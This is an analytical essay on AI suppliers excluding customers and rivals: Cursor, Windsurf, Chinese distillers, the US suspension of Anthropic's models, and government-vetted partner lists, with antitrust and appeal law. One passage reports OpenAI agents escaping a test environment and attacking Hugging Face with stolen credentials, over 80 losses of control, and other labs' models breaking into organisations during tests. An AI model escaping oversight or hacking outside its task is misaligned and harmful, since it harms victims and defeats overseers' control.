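One supplier's safeguards can also send a developer to another supplier. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had similarly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became more difficult to distil. How long exclusion delays a developer therefore depends on the least protected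 model that is still good enough to learn from. By contrast, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which were not available to the general public.

Chip controls do not have that weakness, because a developer short of computing power is short of it whichever model it wants to copy. They do have other weaknesses, because developers can look for computing power elsewhere. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. After mid-February 2027, when the 90 days run out, it will be harder to tell which of the two causes is behind any further delay.

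## Checking whether an exclusion serves the supplier's own interests

The Chinese developers that Anthropic shuts out are also its competitors, so it benefits from excluding them whether or not they are dangerous. Its safety reasons may still be sincere. A safety reason is a pretext if the supplier would not have acted on it without the commercial benefit.

Outsiders rarely see how a supplier reached a decision, so they have to infer its motive from what it did, to whom and when. OpenAI's attempt to cut off the coding tool Cursor in 2026 is a useful case because OpenAI published its reasons and then changed its mind.

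### OpenAI's break with Cursor

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, among others. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and OpenAI gave notice two weeks later.

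OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites two past breaches as grounds for distrusting the new owner. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. xAI committed the other breach, which Musk admitted under oath. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* identifies it as distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also says that xAI's terms are similar to its own. If so, xAI forbids its customers to do what it did to OpenAI, and is as badly placed as Rawls's intolerant sect to complain about being excluded.

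OpenAI also wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, which it had not yet released. It normally relies on a custom contract to ensure that a partner as large as SpaceX uses its models safely and within its terms. The contract can't do this if the partner ignores it, so a record of broken contracts is relevant to safety even if the earlier breaches hurt only OpenAI.

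A change-of-control clause let OpenAI cancel the contract for a limited time after Cursor got a new owner. Companies ask for such clauses to avoid being tied to a partner they never chose. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra.

Musk answered on X, "I couldn't care less", and called Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, untrustworthy, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said he was talking to OpenAI about a solution and played down the loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that he put OpenAI's models at roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic, while Engadget gives the figure as 5% of its customers.

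On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. The agreement that replaced the cutoff on 2 December also gave Cursor access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams had made the arrangement possible. OpenAI did not describe that progress or the stronger protections it said it had obtained.

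Clubic cites speculation by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed either guess.

### Anthropic's restrictions on Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic had made two similar decisions the year before. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. Anthropic then launched its Claude 4 models but did not supply them directly to Windsurf. In June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3 models. He said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the models.

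Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained access to Claude almost immediately.

At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

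| | Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it cut or planned to cut | Nearly all direct access to Claude 3; no direct access to Claude 4 at launch | Access through the programming interface | All direct supply from 12 November; new models at once |
| What came before | Reports of a takeover by OpenAI | An alleged breach by OpenAI's staff | A takeover by SpaceX |
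| Stated reason | Scarce computing power, and reluctance to supply OpenAI | Breach of terms | The owner's past breaches, and accountability for Astra |
| What remained | Users' own Claude accounts | Benchmarking and safety evaluations | Users' own OpenAI accounts, and OpenAI's Codex add-on |

Anthropic did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous, so it was not using safety as a pretext. Five days was very short notice for a business with customers of its own. The restriction on OpenAI at least rested on alleged conduct, and the exception for safety evaluations was good because it let OpenAI's researchers keep looking for dangerous flaws in Claude. But the term OpenAI allegedly broke protects Anthropic's business rather than public safety, since a company can build a competing coding tool without endangering anyone.

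### Comparing competitors with other customers

A supplier acting on safety grounds should treat customers that pose the same risk alike, whether or not they compete with it. Suppose a shipping group had bought Cursor, and another company in the group had once broken its contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI would have cancelled in that case too, rivalry isn't needed to explain its distrust of SpaceX. OpenAI cited no such case in its August statement, so outsiders have nothing to compare with its treatment of SpaceX.

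Distillation makes the comparison harder. A shipping group has no reason to train a model that competes with OpenAI's, so in practice only rivals break the rule against it, and OpenAI can consistently enforce the rule only against them. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats distillation as a competitive risk to suppliers, and notes that Cursor could have given SpaceX a large, concentrated supply of answers about debugging and code review for training Grok.

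A supplier's willingness to serve competitors is also evidence about its motives. OpenAI launched Codex in 2025 and kept supplying Cursor for more than a year, though the two tools competed for the same programmers. So OpenAI was probably not trying to eliminate every alternative to Codex. It may still have objected to a competitor that also had its own advanced model. IDC thought the cutoff would strengthen Codex by removing one of the best alternatives for writing code with OpenAI's models.

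Anthropic has treated two rivals' purchases very differently. It cut Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy the company. But it promised to increase the computing power for Claude in Cursor, whose buyer, SpaceX, also competes with Anthropic. That promise came hours after OpenAI's announcement about Cursor. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's data centres, for which it pays $1.25 billion a month, according to TechCrunch. If Anthropic cited safety as its reason for cutting off another tool bought by a rival, its treatment of Cursor would weaken that explanation.

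### Looking for a narrower remedy

A supplier that mainly wants to reduce a risk should be interested in any way of doing so that is less drastic than exclusion. OpenAI could have asked an outside auditor to check whether its models' answers were in Grok's training data. It could also have limited how many requests Cursor sent, or required Cursor to store the answers where SpaceX's model developers could not reach them. OpenAI did not mention any such offer in August, though it may have made one privately.

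The planned cutoff was only partial. OpenAI explained on a help page that programmers could keep using its models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, the Codex add-on, or a cloud provider such as Amazon. They would have lost some features, such as autocomplete and agents that run in the cloud. IDC points out that OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each programmer who used its interface, which could make misuse easier to trace.

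This compromise only partly fits a worry about distillation. The answers would still have appeared in a program that SpaceX owned, which could have recorded them. OpenAI may have thought the smaller volume made this acceptable. But the compromise also suited OpenAI commercially, because programmers who switched to the Codex add-on would have become its own customers.

It made more sense to withhold Astra at once while leaving the older models available. A stronger model is more useful to anyone who wants to copy it, and xAI could already have learned a good deal from the older ones.

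The December agreement shows that OpenAI could eventually accept something less than a cutoff. If engineers needed three months to build the protections, OpenAI had a good reason to give notice first, because its right to cancel was about to expire. But a company that mainly wanted better commercial terms would also have given notice and then negotiated. The text of the agreement would help show which explanation is right. A clause letting OpenAI check SpaceX's training data would be good evidence that distillation was the real concern, while an agreement mostly about prices and data centres would suggest otherwise.

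### A breach or a takeover

When a supplier excludes a customer straight after the customer commits a breach, the breach is the most likely reason. An exclusion that follows a takeover of the customer is harder to interpret, because the takeover changes the risk and the supplier's commercial interests at the same time.

Cursor's exclusion followed a takeover. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models, and the breaches OpenAI cited were by other companies Musk ran. OpenAI did not say in its statement what Twitter had done, but Musk had announced in December 2022 that he was pausing OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. If that was the breach, Twitter was the supplier and OpenAI the customer, so the episode is evidence of how Musk's companies treat contracts but not of how they use AI models.

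His admission about xAI is much better evidence. However, he made it during a trial that ended in May, and OpenAI kept supplying Cursor all summer. Cursor had been working with SpaceX since April. SpaceX said in June that the two had been training a model together for months, and in July they released Grok 4.5. So there was reason to worry well before August that SpaceX would collect OpenAI's answers through Cursor.

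OpenAI may have raised the matter privately, or it may have had no right to cancel until the takeover was complete. Its emphasis on the change-of-control clause makes the second explanation plausible. The delay in cancelling is therefore weak evidence of a pretext, although it suggests that OpenAI could tolerate the risk for a few months.

A takeover can also be a good reason to exclude a company. After 14 August, SpaceX could order Cursor to hand over the answers, much as a Chinese parent company could order its German subsidiary to hand over access to Claude. SpaceX had also bought a company whose technology could help xAI, which had distilled OpenAI's models before. This is a more specific reason for exclusion than anything Anthropic holds against the German car-seat maker.

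### Suppliers that break their own norms

A supplier can also exclude others for breaking a norm it does not follow itself. OpenAI objects when others train on its models' answers without permission, but *The New York Times* and other publishers have sued OpenAI for training on their articles without permission. OpenAI says copyright law allows this. Breaking a signed contract is different from using a published article, but the publishers could reasonably see the two as similar.

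The more serious comparison concerns accountability for dangerous models. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Six weeks after the attack, OpenAI told Cursor that it had to be sure customers would use Astra properly.

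California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this on 16 November. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives more of the complaint:

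- About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted some two and a half days.
- OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.
- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that there were 80 cyberattacks. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control, and nobody has confirmed that each one involved an attack. A supplier that counts and reports its failures will look worse in a lawsuit than one that never counted them.

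Bonta makes two legal claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to steps the company had taken since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

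He is right that OpenAI is not alone. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that, by Anthropic's account, Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company that summer. Days before California's suit, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking a pause in development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but not to the charge that it tested its models carelessly.

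These failures don't prove that OpenAI was wrong about SpaceX, because a company with safety failures of its own can still correctly judge that another company is unsafe. The conduct also differed in intent, since xAI's developers chose to distil OpenAI's models, whereas nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. If suppliers needed a clean record to exclude applicants, the largest companies would have to accept every applicant, however dangerous.

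It seems fairer to ask whether a supplier accepts consequences like those it imposes. After the attack, OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra and let outside investigators publish their findings. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after telling Cursor that it would get no new models. OpenAI evidently thought that better safeguards could make up for its own record within two months. It did not publicly offer SpaceX the same chance in August, though by December it was willing to do something similar.

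### Choosing customers under American law

OpenAI probably did not need a safety reason, because American law usually lets companies choose their customers. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) that a trader may choose whom to deal with, as long as it does not aim to create or maintain a monopoly. If companies had to share what they built with competitors, they would have less reason to build anything valuable, and judges would have to set the terms of sharing.

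*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller competitor owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint pass to all four. The larger company then ended the arrangement and would not even sell its competitor lift tickets at the full retail price. The competitor's market share fell from about 20% to 11% over four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had turned down profitable sales without a good business reason. A jury could conclude that it was accepting a loss to weaken its competitor.

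The Court made the exception very narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon, a telephone company, had allegedly given competitors poor access to its network. The Court ruled for Verizon and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. Verizon had dealt with those competitors only because a statute required it to, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was giving up profits to hurt them. A regulator was also already supervising the network.

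A later case about Facebook is closer to AI models because it concerned a programming interface. The Federal Trade Commission objected to Facebook's policy of denying access to apps that competed with it. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg held that Facebook had no general duty to give competitors access. He thought Facebook might have broken the law by cutting off particular apps that already had access, but it had done so in 2013, too long ago for the commission to get the order it wanted.

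Cursor resembles the smaller ski company in one respect, because OpenAI had supplied it voluntarily, and presumably profitably, for years. But OpenAI would still have let Cursor's users buy the same models at its normal prices, which is roughly what the Aspen company refused to do. OpenAI also had no obvious monopoly. If Truell's figure is right, most people used Cursor with other companies' models, so a claim under these cases would probably fail for lack of a monopoly before a court considered OpenAI's motives.

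### Refusal to supply in the European Union

Dominant companies face stricter rules under EU law, and a market share above 50% is normally enough to presume dominance. But even a dominant company can usually refuse to share its facilities with competitors. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home delivery service. The Court of Justice held that refusing would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the smaller paper could not do without.

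The Court has been stricter when a company stops supplying an existing customer. United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, cut off a Danish distributor that had helped advertise a competitor's bananas. In 1978 the Court held that a dominant company may defend its interests but may not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. A dominant AI supplier that cut off the maker of a coding tool for joining a rival would face much the same objection. It could answer that its case, unlike the Danish distributor's, involves a record of copying the supplier's products.

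The Court also relaxed the *Bronner* test for platforms in 2025. Google had refused to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The Court held that when a company has built a platform for other companies to use, a refusal can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform. Suppliers build programming interfaces for other companies to use, so a dominant supplier might well fall under this rule, though no court has yet ruled on this.

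### Safety as a defence

The Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company to refuse access that would compromise the security of its platform, but the company has to show the danger rather than just assert it.

In 1991, an EU court rejected the nail gun maker Hilti's argument that it had made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails because those nails were unsafe. The court said that Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. It held that a dominant company could not drive out products it considered dangerous on its own initiative. This reasoning is less convincing for AI, where there may be no authority to ask. An AI supplier is also usually worried about what people will do with its own product, which gives it a better claim to decide than Hilti had over other companies' nails.

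American courts accept a valid business reason for refusing to deal, but they check whether it is genuine. Kodak stopped selling copier parts to independent repair companies, and said it did so partly to protect the quality of repairs, because customers might blame its machines for a repairer's mistake. In 1992 the Supreme Court let the repair companies' case go to trial. It noted that Kodak also described its customers as sophisticated enough to work out what a copier would cost over its lifetime. That did not fit well with the claim that they couldn't tell a bad machine from a bad repair.

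Safety is a weaker defence when competitors act together. An American society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Suppliers that jointly exclude a customer therefore take a larger legal risk than a supplier that decides alone.

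No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer broke competition law by refusing to supply an AI model. In the closest dispute, AI companies were the excluded customers. In December 2025 the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta had said the chatbots were straining a system it had built for other purposes.

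Other EU rules let cloud customers switch suppliers at two months' notice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they don't protect customers whose supplier withdraws. It is also unsettled whether the rules cover AI models. Programmers in Europe who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor were therefore protected only by the notice period in a contract they had never seen, between two other companies.

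## Who keeps the list, and how an exclusion can be appealed

When a supplier alone decides to turn a customer away, the customer at least knows whom to complain to. In June 2026 the US government began taking part in decisions about who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. After that, customers could lose access to a model, or never get it, without knowing who had decided or why.

### The order and the shutdown

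On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before other outsiders got it, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it next. The order ruled out using any of this as authority for compulsory licensing, and it gave nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government.

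A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier, according to people cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

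At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

The government cited national security. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Irish Times reported that several officials were already worried that someone could use Mythos against critical infrastructure such as the financial system. These are reasonable grounds for acting quickly. If the safeguards had failed generally, anyone with an account could have used a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public, and officials could not have known within hours how serious the problem was.

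Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things, and that nobody had shown it a harmful result. It argued that no developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with a flaw this small. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

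Anthropic had every reason to play the problem down, but an outsider, former Facebook security head Alex Stamos, agreed with the company. O'Brien reported that Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models also pose. The directive covered Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's comparable ones, so if models this capable were too dangerous for foreigners, it did little to reduce that danger.

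The administration said the directive had nothing to do with its dispute with Anthropic over military use. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the weakness could end the standoff, which is consistent with safety being the real concern. But Hegseth then wrote on X that every passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of his department. His post made the official explanation harder to believe, though it doesn't show why Lutnick acted.

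### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A supplier can see roughly where a request comes from and which card pays for it, but it can't use these to reliably tell Americans abroad from locals, or foreigners in the United States from Americans. With so little time, the only way Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreigner was to exclude everyone.

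Judged as a vetting system, the directive excluded everyone it named, but it also wrongly excluded every American user. Most of the foreigners it named were presumably harmless too, so almost all the exclusions it caused were wrongful.

With more notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for customers that already check their employees' citizenship, such as defence contractors, while it built a check for everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make the next directive easier to follow precisely, but people might then have to show a passport to use a chatbot even for everyday tasks such as writing a cover letter.

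A ban that excluded only foreigners would still have done serious harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose. She pointed out that it kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access.

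### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first made sense because officials could check a short list of organisations and could not check the general public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive.

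In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a better safeguard, which also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the public had to go without the model while Anthropic built new ones.

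The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation and partly its own proposals, and some may well improve safety. But they go far beyond repairing one weakness. An official who can withhold approval indefinitely can ask for a great deal in return, and Anthropic was negotiating while its two best models were off the market.

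Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly did not authorise a compulsory approval system.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI had judged that the model was below "Critical", the level in its risk framework that Astra later reached.

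Accounts of who chose the 20 partners differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and then sent officials a list. But according to *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026), Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably the better guide, since he had less reason to be diplomatic with his own employees.

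OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users who needed them. The company said it had agreed to the process because that was the quickest route to a general release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

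The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such a request is not really voluntary. The government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it declined, even if no official threatened it. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it wanted good relations with the government and agreeing meant only a short delay. But a scheme that companies can't safely decline needs the same protections as a compulsory one.

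### What is known about the trusted partners

In July, citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval.

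The denial causes a practical problem even if it is true. A contractor that protects an Ohio water company's computers might be told that it will not get early access to a new model. The supplier could say that the government objected, while officials insist that suppliers make their own decisions. The contractor can't get a mistake corrected until it finds out who made it, and Trump's order gives it no enforceable right to an answer from the government.

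The agencies finished the testing framework in early August. They went through it with selected companies, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of the contents leaked and appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
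- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.
- Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. The closest thing to a public criterion is the order's stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as set out by Trump. The Ohio contractor could argue that it serves that purpose, but so could thousands of other firms, and the order contains no method for ranking them.

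De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access by August. She calls the list of those organisations industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and small firms have no standing to negotiate a place on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

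The secrecy can also put some developers at a disadvantage. A company that has read the rules can build its safeguards to satisfy them, while a competitor that hasn't must guess. Smaller labs missed the August meetings, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who say the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

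There is little public information about the list after that point. In December the administration was working on a different arrangement, the voluntary AI safety accord that six companies had signed in September. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Neither step concerns who gets early access to a model. The government still openly helps choose some users, since it reviews applications for the highest level of Anthropic's verification programme with the company. It is unclear whether the wider list still operates or how many organisations are on it.

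### Supplier, executive or independent body

The supplier, the executive branch, or an independent body created by Congress could decide who gets access. The independent body doesn't exist yet, so its column in the table is partly a guess.

| | Supplier | Executive | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the model and its users' accounts, but little about foreign attackers | Has secret intelligence, but few AI specialists | Depends on what the other two must hand over |
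| Self-interest | May gain when a rival loses access | Can favour allies and punish critics | May grow too close to the companies it reviews |
| Accountability | To customers under contract, and to shareholders | To voters, Congress and the courts, if they can see what it did | To Congress and the courts, under published rules |
| Speed | Hours | Hours | Days at best |

The executive's main advantage is what it knows about threats. For example, the NSA may know that a company that looks respectable to everyone else is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But officials also have to understand the model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubted that they did. He wrote that the administration had hired an experienced person to run its AI testing centre and fired him within days, and that the centre's staff were reportedly under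 a stop-work order for much of the crisis. He thought the administration did not know which standards would satisfy it, so it would refuse every request for a general release.

Self-interest is a more serious problem when the executive branch decides whom to exclude than when a supplier does. A supplier that excludes a competitor can damage the competitor's business, but the competitor can usually buy another model. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but if the list were secret, outsiders could not tell, and even an honest administration could not prove that it hadn't done this.

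Foreign customers have a similar worry. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the June directive showed other countries that the United States could cut them off at will, and that some may turn to Chinese models instead. An independent American body would be better than a telephone call from the Commerce Secretary to a chief executive, but it would not fully reassure foreign customers, because Congress could change the body's instructions.

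Ball would give much of the work to private auditors. The government would license them, as it does accountants, and they would check whether developers keep to their own safety plans. He thinks private bodies could pay enough to attract experts, buy computing power quickly and win acceptance abroad more easily than a US agency. He grants that the auditors would at first hold companies only to rules the companies wrote themselves, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write better ones. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which such auditors would examine.

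His auditors would judge developers, not customers, so they would not by themselves decide who gets a model. But they could check whether a supplier applies its published criteria consistently, for instance by comparing applicants it rejected with similar ones it accepted. They would need protection from the companies they audit, because an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to overlook unfair rejections.

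No single decision-maker is best on every criterion, which is a reason to divide the work. Suppliers can handle ordinary applications, since they know their products and receive far more requests than any agency could read. Officials can pass on warnings about particular applicants and order an emergency stop. The independent body would hear appeals against decisions by either. It would need the power to demand a supplier's logs and, under security clearance, the government's evidence. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) laid out for lawmakers the choice between keeping testing voluntary and requiring it by law. Any law on testing would be a natural place to create the appeals body.

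### What a fair procedure needs

People who might be excluded need criteria they can read before they apply. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, which for decades used published measures such as key length. A company could look up whether the rules covered its product, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A model's ability to attack computers is harder to measure than key length, but officials could still publish the categories of ability that trigger a review and the kinds of organisation that may have early access.

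A supplier should give notice before excluding a customer wherever delay is safe. It can usually wait a few days for an explanation, which may be as simple as a security firm having started to test a new client's network. Cutting off access immediately makes sense when someone appears to be attacking a hospital.

Written reasons show the excluded party what to dispute. A company cannot answer "national security concerns," but it can answer "your majority owner changed in May, and we could not identify the new one" by sending a share register the next day. De Mooy would let officials black out secret details, but only narrowly. She also wants every review of a model to end in one of a few defined results, such as release, release with conditions, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. This would stop officials from keeping a developer waiting without a formal decision.

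A time limit on appeals matters more for AI models than for most products. Ball says developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, a party that wins its appeal after a year might gain access to a model no better than those anyone can download.

De Mooy proposes that a model should go on sale if officials don't decide within the time limit. An agency that wants to restrict the model would then have to make its case in time. Without this rule, it could block the sale by doing nothing, without having to defend the restriction.

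Automatic release after a missed deadline suits a developer's model better than a new customer's application. Nobody should get a model that can break into well-protected systems just because a reviewer was ill and the decision was late. If the deadline for a new applicant passes, the case could go to the independent body instead. Existing customers have already passed the checks and may have built a business on the model, so they should get their access back if the supplier or the government suspends them and fails to justify it in time.

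Someone who did not make the decision should hear the appeal. De Mooy suggests another government authority, while the Center for American Progress wants access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and expensive, and the Ohio contractor could not afford a lawsuit over one model. The contractor needs something closer to a tribunal that decides from written submissions within two weeks, with a court available afterwards for large or unusual cases. A vote in Congress would make sense only for orders that affect the whole public.

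American courts already offer some help in national security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply. But Ralls had lost property, and a customer never admitted to a list would find it harder to show that the government had taken anything from her. The main US export control law also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. If Lutnick relied on that law, Anthropic would have had to argue mainly from the Constitution.

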